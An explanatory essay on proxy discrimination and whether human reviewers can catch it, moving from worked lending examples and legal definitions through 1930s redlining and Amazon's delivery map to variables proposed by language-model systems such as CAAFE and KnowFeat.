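# Can human reviewers catch proxy discrimination in variables proposed by AI?

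## What a proxy variable is and what it means to catch one

Proxy discrimination is worse treatment of a protected group through a variable that doesn't name the group but is useful at least partly because it correlates with membership in the group. A variable is a piece of information about a person that a model uses to make a prediction (machine-learning papers call it a "feature"). A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. Concern about proxy discrimination is older than computers, but it has grown as lenders, insurers and employers use software to search large collections of data for anything that predicts repayment, claims or job performance. Many organisations rely on people to review the variables the software finds and reject those that stand in for a protected attribute. How well reviewers do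 this depends first on what counts as a proxy, and lawyers, regulators and computer scientists disagree about that.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. One in five applicants from A will default, and one in ten from B. The lender may not use group membership, but its files record whether each applicant lives in area N.

| | Area N | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
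| Group A | 80 of 400 default (20%) | 20 of 100 default (20%) |
| Group B | 10 of 100 default (10%) | 40 of 400 default (10%) |
| Everyone | 90 of 500 default (18%) | 60 of 500 default (12%) |

The upper rows show that within each group, people in N default at the same rate as people elsewhere. In the bottom row, which combines the two groups, people in N default 50% more often, so a lender who sees only that row would find living in N a useful warning sign. But living in N predicts default only because it predicts group membership.

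### What makes area N a proxy

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, set two conditions for proxy discrimination. A practice that looks neutral must fall more heavily on a protected group, and it must be useful to whoever adopts it at least partly for that reason. Area N meets both. A lender who refuses everyone there turns away 400 of the 500 members of A and 100 of the 500 members of B. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats the second condition as a case of what econometricians call omitted-variable bias, and tests for it by adding the missing attribute to the model and checking whether the weight on the suspect variable changes. When group is added here, the weight on area falls from six percentage points to zero, so area was predictive only because it stood in for group. Neither condition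 requires the lender to intend this or to know anything more than that area improves its predictions.

Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict some cancers. Members are more likely to have such a variant in the family, which is presumably why the model uses membership. Membership is a proxy for genetic information because it would stop predicting claims in a model that controlled for the genes. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race. A reviewer who asked only about race would suspect membership as a proxy for race, and might clear it on learning that race doesn't explain why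 it predicts claims.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, use a much looser definition, under which a proxy is any variable that correlates with a protected attribute. Living in N has a correlation of 0.6 with belonging to A, where 0 means no linear link and 1 a perfect one, so area N qualifies again, as would many other variables. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared the rival definitions and warned of "proxy fishing", in which an auditor has so many ways to measure an association that almost any variable can be called a proxy. Tschantz found a cluster of related concerns rather than one clear definition.

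Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, separate two useful elements of that comparison, proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity is the degree to which someone could recreate the protected attribute from the variable. Guessing "A" for every resident of N and "B" for everyone else would be right for about 800 of the 1,000 applicants, against 500 for a blind guess. (More refined formulas belong with the statistical tests.) Proxy use is whether the variable affects the model's output. Weerts and colleagues point out that software could probably infer skin colour from a collection of face photographs, but that does not mean every system built on those photographs does so to anyone's disadvantage. Likewise, a lender may have the area on file but use a model that gives it no weight.

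Weerts and colleagues also distinguish simple proxies from complex ones. A simple proxy is a single variable that reveals the attribute. In a widely used extract from the 1994 US census, one column records each person's relationship to the householder. Of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one are men, and of the 2,331 listed as "wife", all but three are women. A complex proxy is a set of variables that reveals the attribute only in combination. Their example is a school that once took only boys and later admitted girls. Attendance alone is a weak predictor of sex, because the school now has many female graduates, and so is age alone. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man.

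A reviewer who reads a list one variable at a time will pass both variables in that pair, with good reason in each case. The problem also arises outside the contrived school example. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) cites a finding by the legal scholar Talia Gillis that the variables in US mortgage data, taken together, predict race better than zip code does.

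### A credit score, where the definitions part company

Area N is an easy case because it has no predictive value beyond group membership. Most variables that lenders care about are mixed. For example, the same lender might also have a credit score, on which 300 members of A and 150 members of B score low. In A, 28% of low scorers default, compared with 8% of the others. In B, the figures are 24% and 4%. The overall default rates are still 20% for A and 10% for B. The score is correlated with group membership, but it also helps predict default within each group.

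In 2007 the US Federal Reserve, at the direction of Congress, studied a similar question using real credit scores. As Kumar and colleagues recount, it combined a national sample of credit records with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. It reasoned that a variable that predicts only by standing in for demographics would stop predicting once the model controlled for them. The variables still predicted, so the Federal Reserve concluded that they were not proxies for race or ethnicity. The invented score also passes this test comfortably.

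Under Prince and Schwarcz's wording, a variable is a proxy if its predictive power comes "at least in part" from tracking the group. If the lender ignores the group, the default rate is about 21 percentage points higher for low scorers than for the rest. Holding the group constant, the gap is 20 points, so one point comes from the score's tracking of the group. Read literally, "at least in part" covers even that one point. A draft rule from Colorado's insurance regulator would also catch it. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, the rule treats any shift in a variable's weight as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination.

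| Test | Area N | Low credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with group A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Guesses of the group that come out right | 80% | 65% |
| Predicts solely through the group | Yes (gap falls from 6 points to 0) | No (gap falls from 21 points to 20) |
| Predicts at least partly through the group | Yes | Yes, by about one point |
| Settles the group with certainty | No | No |

The definition in the last row is stricter. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) calls a variable a proxy if, in some context, its value logically implies the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues read UK cases on direct discrimination as setting a similarly strict test, under which everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. Area N meets neither test, because 100 members of B live there. A definition that doesn't count area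 N as a proxy seems too narrow for a reviewer, even if it suits a court.

The literal reading of "at least in part" has the opposite fault. When two groups default at different rates, the model's weight on nearly any variable that differs between them will shift a little once group membership is added. Someone has to decide how large a shift matters, and none of these wordings gives a threshold. Prince and Schwarcz do not insist on the literal reading. They treat insurers' use of credit information as a plausible but unproven case of proxy discrimination, noting that much of the evidence suggests that credit information measures how careful policyholders are.

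In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), a researcher at the lending company Upstart, objects to the Federal Reserve's test for a different reason. The result depends on the outcome being predicted, so the same variable can be a proxy in one model and not in another. Prince and Schwarcz consider that dependence essential, since they want to know why a variable is useful. Sharma would measure capacity alone, but then has to make an exception for credit scores, which the industry accepts even though they clearly differ between demographic groups. Sharma therefore proposes that each organisation set its own threshold, using accepted variables as reference points. That is workable, but it means accepting that measuring capacity alone cannot distinguish a credit score from area N.

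Controlling for the group and looking again is also difficult in practice with a complex model, because there is no agreed way to measure how much a single variable contributes. Kumar and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve worked with linear models, in which each variable has one coefficient and a shift is easy to see.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

Keeping the group out of the data does not stop a model from reproducing part of the gap between groups. In the example, the lender has already left the group out, and a model that learns from area alone assigns a risk of 18% to everyone in N and 12% to everyone else. The average predicted risk is then 16.8% for members of A and 13.2% for members of B, a gap of 3.6 percentage points, compared with a true gap of ten. Leaving the group out also introduces a new error, because the model assigns a risk of 18% to the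 100 members of B in area N, although they default at 10%, as other members of B do.

Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, call the cause "redundant encodings". Other data in the file also encode membership of the group, so removing the column that states it removes little information. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, takes up their argument with the example of a bank and its customers' postcodes. Variables that encode group membership are often relevant to the decision too, so removing them all makes the predictions worse.

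Datasets vary a good deal in how redundantly they encode protected attributes, and even a large one may not reveal them all. Ceccon and colleagues trained models to predict a protected attribute from the rest of a dataset. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In the census extract, the scores were 0.93 for sex and 0.99 for marital status. In Compas, a set of criminal-justice records, the score for race was only 0.69. Health data may be closer to the second case. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* reports that additional electronic health information revealed little more about patients' race and ethnicity.

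Prince and Schwarcz expect proxy discrimination to be worst when a protected attribute predicts the outcome in a way that nothing else in the data captures more directly. Their clearest example is the gene for Huntington's disease. If an insurer's model can't use the genetic test, it will use family history or visits to a support group's website instead. If those are also forbidden, it will use less intuitive proxies, such as viewing habits, spending or location. Sometimes the protected attribute is itself only a proxy. If a job requires tall people and the data doesn't include height, a model may use applicants' Netflix viewing to predict their sex, and sex to predict their height. Adding height to the data makes those proxies unnecessary.

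The same might hold for area N. If members of A default more often only because they earn less, good income data could make area redundant, but area will stay useful if the reason is something nobody records. A reviewer can't tell which of these is true from the words "area of residence", and Prince and Schwarcz call it "immensely difficult, if not impossible" to judge in advance how likely a model is to discriminate by proxy.

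Removing proxies may work better than that suggests. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the variables most closely related to the protected attribute, one after another, the attribute became harder to recover, and unfairness caused by biased training labels decreased. But they had data on the protected attribute, could rank every variable by how closely it was related to that attribute, and for this test used tables with a modest number of columns. A reviewer with a list of variable names and descriptions has none of these advantages.

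### Two legal doctrines, and signals that people can fake

US law classifies these cases differently, by the decision-maker's reason for using the variable. Disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute, or of a stand-in chosen for that purpose. Redlining by postcode is the classic example of using a stand-in, but the Supreme Court drew the line more exactly in *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993). An employer had dismissed a worker whose pension was about to vest. The Court held that years of service are not the same thing as age, although they rise with it, and that the worker could not win on that ground alone. The Court added that the case would have been different if the employer had targeted pension status because it assumed such employees were likely to be older.

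A rule has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but produces unjustified unequal results, whatever anyone intended. If the lender refuses everyone in area N, it approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. Here the ratio is one quarter. The organisation can answer that it has a legitimate business need, and the other side can reply that a less discriminatory alternative was available, meaning a model that predicts about as well with smaller differences between groups. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues described a general consensus that this doctrine covered consumer credit, but US credit rules changed in 2026.

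Proxy discrimination can fall under either doctrine. It is disparate treatment when intentional, and Prince and Schwarcz class the unintentional kind as a form of disparate impact. Software mostly produces the unintentional kind. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, but the disparate impact claims were still pending when Swisher wrote. European law draws the line differently. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) says that accidental discrimination by proxy usually counts as indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact. Weerts and colleagues add that direct discrimination in European law requires no intent, so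 using a criterion with an "inextricable" link to a protected attribute, such as pregnancy to sex, can count as direct discrimination and generally cannot be justified.

A variable can also have a disparate impact when it hardly acts as a proxy. In the earlier example, a lender who refuses low scorers approves 40% of A and 70% of B. This also fails the four-fifths rule, although nearly all of the score's value comes from distinguishing between borrowers within each group. Area N and a low credit score look alike to a reviewer with no data on group membership, because both are associated with more defaults.

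Reviewers have a second fault to look for, which has nothing to do with protected groups. A gameable signal is a variable that a person can easily change to get a better decision, without changing what the organisation wants to predict. The insurer's Facebook variable is one, because a customer who hears about the surcharge can leave the group in a few seconds without changing their genes. A count of sudden stops, recorded by a device in the car, is not gameable in this way, because a driver who brakes more gently to earn a discount really does become safer to insure. The Facebook variable shows that one variable can have both faults.

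### How to score a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 proposed variables, 20 of which are proxies. The reviewer flags 14 of the 20 proxies and 27 of the 180 harmless variables.

The hit rate, the share of true proxies that the reviewer flags, is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless variables that the reviewer flags, is 27 out of 180, or 15%. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer could get a perfect hit rate by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. The reviewer misses six proxies, which go into use. Only 14 of the 41 flags (34%) are correct, but the reviewer is still clearly useful, since 41 random flags would catch only about four proxies.

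The share of flags that are right is low because proxies are rare. If only four of the 200 variables were proxies, the same two rates would make about 9% of flags right. Colleagues who see flag after flag turn out to be wrong may well start ignoring them, even though the reviewer is as good at spotting proxies as before. Plain accuracy misleads in the other direction. This reviewer is right about 167 of the 200 variables, or 83.5%, but somebody who approved the whole list unread would be right about 180, or 90%, while catching no proxies.

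All of this depends on knowing which 20 variables are proxies. An organisation ordinarily sees only 41 flags and 159 approvals. It can investigate the flags and learn, with some work, that 14 were correct. But the six proxies the reviewer missed are among the approvals, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the rest. The records would look the same if the reviewer had missed 60. A firm can therefore know how many variables its reviewers flagged, and even how many of those flags were justified, without knowing its hit rate.

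Checking the approvals as well would require data on the protected attribute, which lenders often lack. According to Kumar and colleagues, US lenders may not ask applicants about race, religion or sex outside mortgage lending, and few use the exception for voluntary self-testing. Many estimate race from surnames and addresses instead.

Which flags count as correct also depends on the definition of a proxy. Suppose ten of the 27 false alarms are variables like the credit score, which correlate with group membership but also predict the outcome within the group. Flagging them is a mistake under the Federal Reserve's test, but if correlation alone made a variable a proxy, the same flags would be correct and the share of correct flags would rise from 34% to 59%.

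One solution is to plant known proxies among the variables. Ceccon and colleagues did this to test a statistical detector. They added to each dataset a variable made of the protected attribute plus random noise, then reduced the noise until the variable matched the attribute exactly. Sharma also tried a test on artificial variables whose proxy capacity was known in advance. The same method would work for human reviewers. If 20 known proxies were added to the list, we could count how many the reviewers caught. Whether that hit rate holds for proxies nobody planted depends on how closely they resemble the planted ones, and group membership with a little noise added is probably much easier to spot than the combination of a former boys' school and a date of birth.

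## Redlining: when neighbourhood stood in for race

Neighbourhood is the best-known proxy for race in US lending. Refusing people credit because of where they live is usually called "redlining", a word that probably comes from maps that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) drew in the 1930s. Congress created the agency in 1933 to rescue homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages in the Depression. It bought their loans from private lenders, refinanced them on easier terms, and came to hold nearly a million. Between 1935 and 1940 it also mapped 239 cities, partly to judge how risky those loans were, with advice from thousands of local brokers and appraisers.

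### Race on the form

Each neighbourhood received a grade from A to D, shown on the maps in green, blue, yellow and red. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) cites a 1937 official description of the grades. In that description, an A area was "homogeneous" and in demand in good times or bad. A B area was like a two-year-old car, still good but not what people bought if they could afford a new one. In a C area, restrictions were expiring and a "lower grade population" was moving in. In a D area, both changes had already happened.

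Each area had a written description giving the reasons for its grade. According to the one for a D area in Tacoma, Washington, the area might have been a "low yellow" but for the "Negroes and low class Foreign families" who lived there. Aaronson and colleagues found many other descriptions in which race seems to have tipped the grade, although house prices, rents and other economic measures also predicted grades.

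Anyone who read the Tacoma form could see that race had contributed to the D grade. This wasn't visible from the coloured map alone, because the grade combined race with the age and price of the houses.

The grade was a poor guide to a person's race. In 1930 Black residents made up 14.6% of the population of D areas and 1.5% of C areas, so a guess that someone in a D area was Black would have been wrong about six times in seven. But *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) reports that almost all the Black residents of the mapped cities lived in D areas, as did about half the white residents of major cities. A lender who refused everyone in D areas would therefore have refused nearly every Black applicant. A reviewer who measured only how often the grade identified a person's race correctly would have badly underestimated this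 effect.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded in 1934, had more influence on new lending. It insured private lenders against default and required them in return to offer lower interest rates, longer terms and smaller down payments. By 1940 it insured 13% of outstanding mortgage debt on small residential properties.

The Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* (1936) told appraisers to look for natural or artificial barriers that would protect a location from "adverse influences". These included business and industrial uses, "lower class occupancy, and inharmonious racial groups". Another paragraph, reproduced in America's Black Holocaust Museum's *The 1936 manual that enshrined racism in America's housing*, told them to check the surrounding area for "incompatible racial and social groups" and predict whether the location would be "invaded". According to notes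 in Trinity College's *FHA Underwriting Manual*, the instructions also said that schools should not have large numbers of pupils from such groups.

The HOLC restricted access to its maps, but outsiders could read the FHA's manual. *An American Dilemma*, Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in the United States, quoted the manual's passage on adverse influences and its advice to favour land whose deeds limited occupancy by race. Readers needed no special skill to spot the proxy, because the manual gave race as the reason for considering the neighbourhood.

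### Whether the maps did the damage

Researchers disagree about how much harm the HOLC's maps themselves caused. Aaronson and colleagues used census data from 1910 to 2010 to compare quarter-mile strips on either side of the boundaries in 149 of the maps. This comparison is difficult because appraisers tended to draw boundaries where neighbourhoods already differed. Along the boundaries between C and D areas, the Black share of the population was already 2.6 percentage points higher on the D side in 1910 and 6.2 points higher in 1930, before the maps were drawn.

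They dealt with this in two ways. First, they laid a half-mile grid over each city and compared the HOLC boundaries with grid lines that did not coincide with them. They gave the most weight to grid lines where, before the maps, the two sides had been diverging in the same way as at the HOLC boundaries. By 1970 the racial gap had grown 11 points more at the HOLC boundaries than at the comparison lines. By 2010 that difference had fallen to about two points.

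Second, they looked only at the real boundaries that were least likely to exist according to their statistical model, some of which an appraiser may have drawn just to close off a shape. The racial gap across these boundaries was almost zero in 1930 but had grown to nine points by 1970.

Areas on either side of B–C boundaries also grew apart, although hardly any Black people had lived on either side. By 1970 the Black share of the population was more than eight percentage points higher on the C side, and home ownership and house values there had fallen behind. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps account for 15 to 30% of the differences between C and D neighbourhoods in Black share and home ownership from 1950 to 1980, and 40% of the difference in house values.

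Fishback and colleagues doubt the maps could have had such an effect, because a map can change lending only if lenders use it. The HOLC had made 90% of its own loans before the mapping began. It gave the FHA three or four copies of the finished maps sometime between 1937 and 1940, and there is little evidence that private lenders saw them. Both sides cite the same letter, in which a Chicago real estate official hopes to "borrow" a map while its keeper isn't looking. Aaronson and colleagues offer it as a sign that some lenders got access, while Fishback and colleagues endorse reading it as evidence of a rule against sharing.

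The FHA destroyed its records of where it had insured loans, so Fishback and colleagues reconstructed them from county land records. They located more than 16,000 FHA-insured and HOLC loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro and placed them on the HOLC's maps.

| Share located in D areas | FHA-insured loans | HOLC loans | Homeowners, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 1.6% | 23.2% | 23.4% |
| Peoria | 2.2% | 19.4% | 29.8% |
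| Greensboro | 1.2% | 17.1% | 18.6% |

The HOLC lent widely in the areas that it later coloured red, but the FHA insured almost no loans there. The two agencies' records with Black borrowers differed in the same way. In Greensboro, Black people were 22.9% of homeowners in 1930 and 21.5% of HOLC borrowers. The FHA insured only one loan to a Black borrower there, although the city had about 1,300 Black homeowners by 1940. It insured no loans to Black borrowers in Peoria and 25 in Baltimore.

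The FHA was already avoiding these areas in 1935 and 1936, before the HOLC finished the first of the three maps in May 1937, and the pattern barely changed afterwards. The FHA had its own information, including a 1935 study of housing data for all 1,167 blocks in Peoria. It had no block data for Baltimore until 1940, yet it was just as restrictive there. Fishback and colleagues suggest that it judged neighbourhoods by their rents or something similar, as its chief housing economist, Homer Hoyt, later recommended for places without block data.

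Eleven of the 25 exceptions in Baltimore were in Morgan Park, a prosperous neighbourhood that a Black college had developed for Black residents. Its deeds barred white occupants, and a stream and a deliberately disconnected street plan separated it from its neighbours. It met the manual's requirements almost perfectly, which suggests that the FHA's appraisers applied the rules on segregation as written.

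The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Chicago is the only city where researchers can compare the two agencies' maps, and Aaronson and colleagues found that the grades matched for about 82% of the city, weighted by population. They accept that where the boundaries coincide, their estimates also include the FHA's influence. Much of the effect they measured could therefore have come from the FHA.

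Another result from Aaronson and colleagues is harder to explain that way. The HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so they compared 27 cities just above that size with 26 just below it. In 1930 home ownership was 48% in the mapped cities and 46% in the others, but by 1980 it was 55% in the mapped cities and 58% in the others. The FHA was a national programme, so its practices alone shouldn't produce a break at 40,000, though 53 small cities is a small sample. Fishback and colleagues have loans from only three cities and only up to 1940, but their evidence on who was redlining in the 1930s still seems stronger because it shows where the loans went. In the journal version of their paper, Fishback and colleagues (2022) conclude that the ways in which the maps could have affected lending were "likely quite limited".

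If that is right, taking away the maps would have achieved little, because the FHA used block statistics, and perhaps rents, to produce much the same exclusion.

### Race leaves the rules but stays in the geography

Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in April 1968, the week after Martin Luther King Jr. was assassinated. It banned racial discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 responded to lenders who refused women credit in their own names, and at first it banned discrimination only by sex and marital status. Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. After these laws, no lender could openly use a manual like the Federal Housing Administration's.

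But neighbourhoods still differed by race. Aaronson and colleagues report that in 1980, Black residents made up 46% of the population of the old D areas and 31% of the old C areas. A lender who avoided the old D areas that year would have turned away a population nearly half Black, without recording anybody's race. The gaps along the old boundaries shrank after the 1970s. Aaronson and colleagues think the new laws may have helped, but they can't separate the laws' effect from other causes.

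Lenders' written criteria no longer mentioned race, so reading them revealed much less, and checking where the loans went became more useful. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 required lenders to publish that information by neighbourhood. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators began examining whether banks were serving the poorer parts of their areas. In 1989 Congress required mortgage lenders to report applicants' race, which put race back on the mortgage form as a way of checking the lender.

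In the basic check, shown in the table above, an examiner maps a lender's loans, works out what share went to mostly Black neighbourhoods, and compares it with the share of homeowners who live there or with other lenders' figures. In Baltimore, the examiner would have compared the FHA's 1.6% with 23.4%. The examiner can do this without knowing the lender's reasoning, but can't tell from the result why the gap exists. Part of the FHA's gap came from its mandate to revive construction, which drew it towards the edges of cities, where there was land to build on. The examiner would need other evidence, such as the manual, to show how much of the gap was deliberate.

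### Amazon's delivery map

In 2015 Amazon began offering free same-day delivery to members of Prime, its $99-a-year subscription. That November two Bloomberg journalists, David Ingold and Spencer Soper, were writing about holiday shopping and wanted to say how many people the service could reach. According to Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016), the source code of Amazon's website contained a list of the ZIP codes (US postcodes) where the service was available. Ingold, who had worked as a reporter in Chicago and knew its neighbourhoods, quickly noticed that much of the South Side was missing. The two finished the shopping story, then matched the list against census data on race.

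Bloomberg published the results in April 2016. According to GeekWire's summary, Black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were about half as likely as white residents to live where Amazon offered the service. In New York, Amazon left out the Bronx and some mostly Black parts of Queens. In Boston, it served the neighbourhoods on every side of Roxbury but not Roxbury itself, where about 59% of residents were Black and 15% were white, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Fortune (2016). *You Can't Use Amazon Prime's Same-Day Service On Most Of The South Side* (Johnson, 2016) reports that the service covered 98% of white residents, 94% of Hispanic residents and 54% of Black residents in Chicago.

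Amazon denied that race played any part, and Bloomberg found no evidence that it did. The company said it considered how many Prime members lived in an area, local demand, the distance to the nearest warehouse, and whether its couriers could deliver there until nine at night. A spokesman called Roxbury an "anomaly" and said that the South Side was too far from the warehouse in Kenosha, Wisconsin.

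Distance can't fully explain which Chicago neighbourhoods Amazon excluded. Johnson points out that Amazon served Oak Lawn, a mostly white suburb eight miles farther south. Prime membership is a better candidate, since richer households were more likely to subscribe, but income doesn't fully explain the exclusions either. In Chicago, New York, Boston and Atlanta, some excluded areas had higher average incomes than areas with the service. But Amazon did serve several mostly Black neighbourhoods on Chicago's West Side, and Mattapan in Boston, which *Amazon offers same-day delivery to every Boston neighborhood, except Roxbury* (2016) describes as 85% African American.

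It is uncertain whether this was proxy discrimination in Prince and Schwarcz's sense. If Amazon treated Black and white areas alike when they had equal membership and were equally far from a warehouse, its criteria may have been useful for reasons unrelated to race, even though the result was very unequal. Testing that would require membership counts for each ZIP code and the locations of the warehouses. Amazon refused Bloomberg's request for data on both.

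Amazon nevertheless promised within days to serve Roxbury. In early May, it promised to cover every ZIP code in the 27 cities where it offered same-day delivery, according to Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016).

A reviewer at Amazon who read the criteria beforehand would have had little reason to object. Counting subscribers is an ordinary way to decide where to send vans, and the number of Prime members in an area had no record of excluding Black customers. Reviewers now suspect postcode immediately because it does have that record, which people spent decades uncovering by reading old forms and counting loans. That work doesn't help them judge a variable with no history. Amazon's criteria produced a map, and someone who knew Chicago happened to look at it, but most variables in a credit or hiring model never produce a picture that anyone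 could recognise.

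## How AI proposes variables: language models and the mugshot study

Amazon's managers chose their own delivery criteria, but an organisation that wants better predictions can now have software propose the variables. It can give a language model a description of its data and ask for new variables, each with a reason and the code to compute it. It can also train a neural network on raw data such as photographs, then ask people to name the pattern the network relies on. Both methods produce variables with sensible names and no history of excluding anyone, so a reviewer has less evidence for judging them than for judging a postcode.

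### A loop that keeps whatever predicts

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, introduced CAAFE, a system that later ones still use as a point of comparison. It works on tables in which each row is, say, a borrower and each column a variable. It repeats these steps ten times:

1. The program assembles a prompt from the user's description of the data, the column names, the type of data in each column, the share of missing values and ten random rows.
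2. A language model, GPT-4 in the main version, replies with a short piece of code that computes one new column. The prompt requires a comment above the code, with the variable's name, a line headed "Usefulness" on what real-world knowledge it adds, and a few sample values.
3. The program runs the code. If the code fails, the error message goes into the next prompt.
4. A separate prediction model trains on the table with and without the new column. The program compares the two versions on data held back from training, over ten random splits.
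5. If the predictions improve on average, the column stays and the next round starts from the larger table. Otherwise the program discards it.

The program measures improvement by accuracy and by AUC, the score Ceccon and colleagues used, which runs from 0.5 (guesswork) to 1 (perfect). Over 14 datasets, CAAFE raised the average AUC from 0.798 to 0.822, though about three-quarters of that gain came from a single dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games. On German Credit, a widely used set of 1,000 loan records, AUC rose only from 0.7824 to 0.7832. Those records include each borrower's sex, marital status and age, and whether they were a foreign worker, and the loop treats these columns like any others.

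When Hollmann and colleagues hid the column names and the description from GPT-4, the average AUC fell back to 0.800. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from GPT-4's knowledge of what the columns mean. They showed that this knowledge includes stereotypes by inventing a dataset in which the only column was a person's first name and the task was to predict whether the person was a doctor or a nurse. In the sample rows, Jack, Frank and Travis were doctors, and Anna, Laura and Sophia were nurses. GPT-4 proposed a variable called "end_with_a". In its Usefulness comment, it wrote that such names "might be more common in females" and that the professions might have a gender bias.

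Hollmann and colleagues point out that the comment makes this proxy very easy to detect, and their software prompts the user to approve the code before running it. They also argue that step 5 gives some protection, because it discards stereotypes the data don't support. Even so, they advise people with demographic data to avoid CAAFE or double-check the variables it generates.

Step 5 does little to stop proxies, because a proxy is useful to a lender only if it predicts the outcome. Area N, the invented neighbourhood that predicted default only because it predicted group membership, would raise AUC from 0.50 to about 0.56 in a model with no other variables, so CAAFE would keep it. Protection therefore depends mostly on whether the comment openly states why the variable might predict the outcome. The comment for "end_with_a" did, but the table contained only first names, so there were few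 other reasons to give.

### What reaches the reviewer

KnowFeat, a system that You, Li and colleagues published in September 2026, gives the reviewer more to read. They designed it for regulated industries, where someone must be able to explain each variable. Besides the table, the language model receives a library of numbered sources. For detecting money laundering, the library held 38 risk indicators, 15 detection rules, 12 expert opinions and evidence from 309 court judgments. The model must state which sources inspired each variable and how they led to it.

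Every candidate then goes through three checks. First, its code must run. Second, the variable must separate the two outcomes better than almost all of 100 columns of random noise, have few missing values, and not duplicate a variable already accepted. Third, it must improve a prediction model. A variable that passes gets a "provenance card" recording its sources, reasoning, code and test results.

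Suppose a lender runs a system like this on its loan records, which contain no information about where borrowers were born. The language model proposes dividing the length of each person's credit history by the number of years since they turned 18. The card, with invented contents, might look like this:

| Part of the card | Contents |
|---|---|
| Name | credit_experience_ratio |
| Description | Length of credit history as a share of adult life |
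| Source | Expert opinion 4: experienced borrowers manage debt better |
| Reasoning | Experience lowers the risk of missed payments, but young people have had less time to gain it, so divide by years of adulthood |
| Code | history_years / (age − 18) |
| Code runs | Pass |
| Beats random noise | Pass |
| Highest correlation with an accepted variable | 0.41 (limit 0.7): pass |
| Missing values | 2% (limit 30%): pass |
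| AUC | Up from 0.760 to 0.763: accepted |

The reasoning is sensible. A reviewer worried about age discrimination might even welcome the variable, because a 24-year-old with three years of credit history gets 0.50 instead of looking inexperienced. A 45-year-old with 22 years of history gets 0.81, while a 45-year-old who moved to the country at 42, and whose foreign credit record didn't transfer, gets 0.11. Few people who grew up in the country would score so low at that age, so the ratio is partly a proxy for national origin, and US credit law prohibits discrimination on that basis.

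Neither column reveals this alone, since many young people have short credit histories and many 45-year-olds were born locally. Together they form a complex proxy, like the former boys' school and a date of birth. The language model has at least put the combination on one line, where a reviewer can think about who would score low. If the columns had been separate, the prediction model could have combined them without anyone seeing it. But the reviewer may still not think of immigrants, because the card mentions only experience and youth.

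The card also lacks the figures that would settle the question, such as average scores for immigrants and for others, or the variable's predictive value within each group. KnowFeat already computes correlations between variables to find duplicates, so it could easily compute a variable's correlation with a protected attribute if the lender had the data. The limit would have to be lower, though, because Area N had a correlation of 0.6 with group membership and would pass a limit of 0.7.

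One of the real cards in You and colleagues' paper shows a more obvious problem. It describes a variable called "high_risk_region_off_hour_ratio", built for simulated digital-currency transactions. The variable measures the share of transactions between six in the evening and eight in the morning, but only in Tibet and Xinjiang, and is zero for everyone elsewhere. It passed all three checks, and its card cites two detection rules, two risk indicators and an expert's opinion that night-time trading in border regions is a hallmark of cross-border laundering.

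Most people in both regions belong to ethnic minorities, mainly Tibetans and Uyghurs, but You and colleagues don't discuss ethnicity. The hours may also be a problem, because China has a single official time zone. If the data use Beijing time, six in the evening in western Xinjiang is mid-afternoon by the sun. The variable might still be a good indicator of laundering, but its sources show only that investigators already suspect these regions. The sources would read much the same if the suspicion were unfair, just as the FHA's appraisers could have cited a manual to support discriminatory appraisals.

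Staff at the Postal Savings Bank of China, where one of the paper's authors works, reviewed some of the cards and reported that the format cut review time from two or three hours per variable to between 15 and 30 minutes. The paper gives no figures on what the staff caught or missed, so reviews may be faster because the cards contain the information reviewers need or because they discourage reviewers from asking questions.

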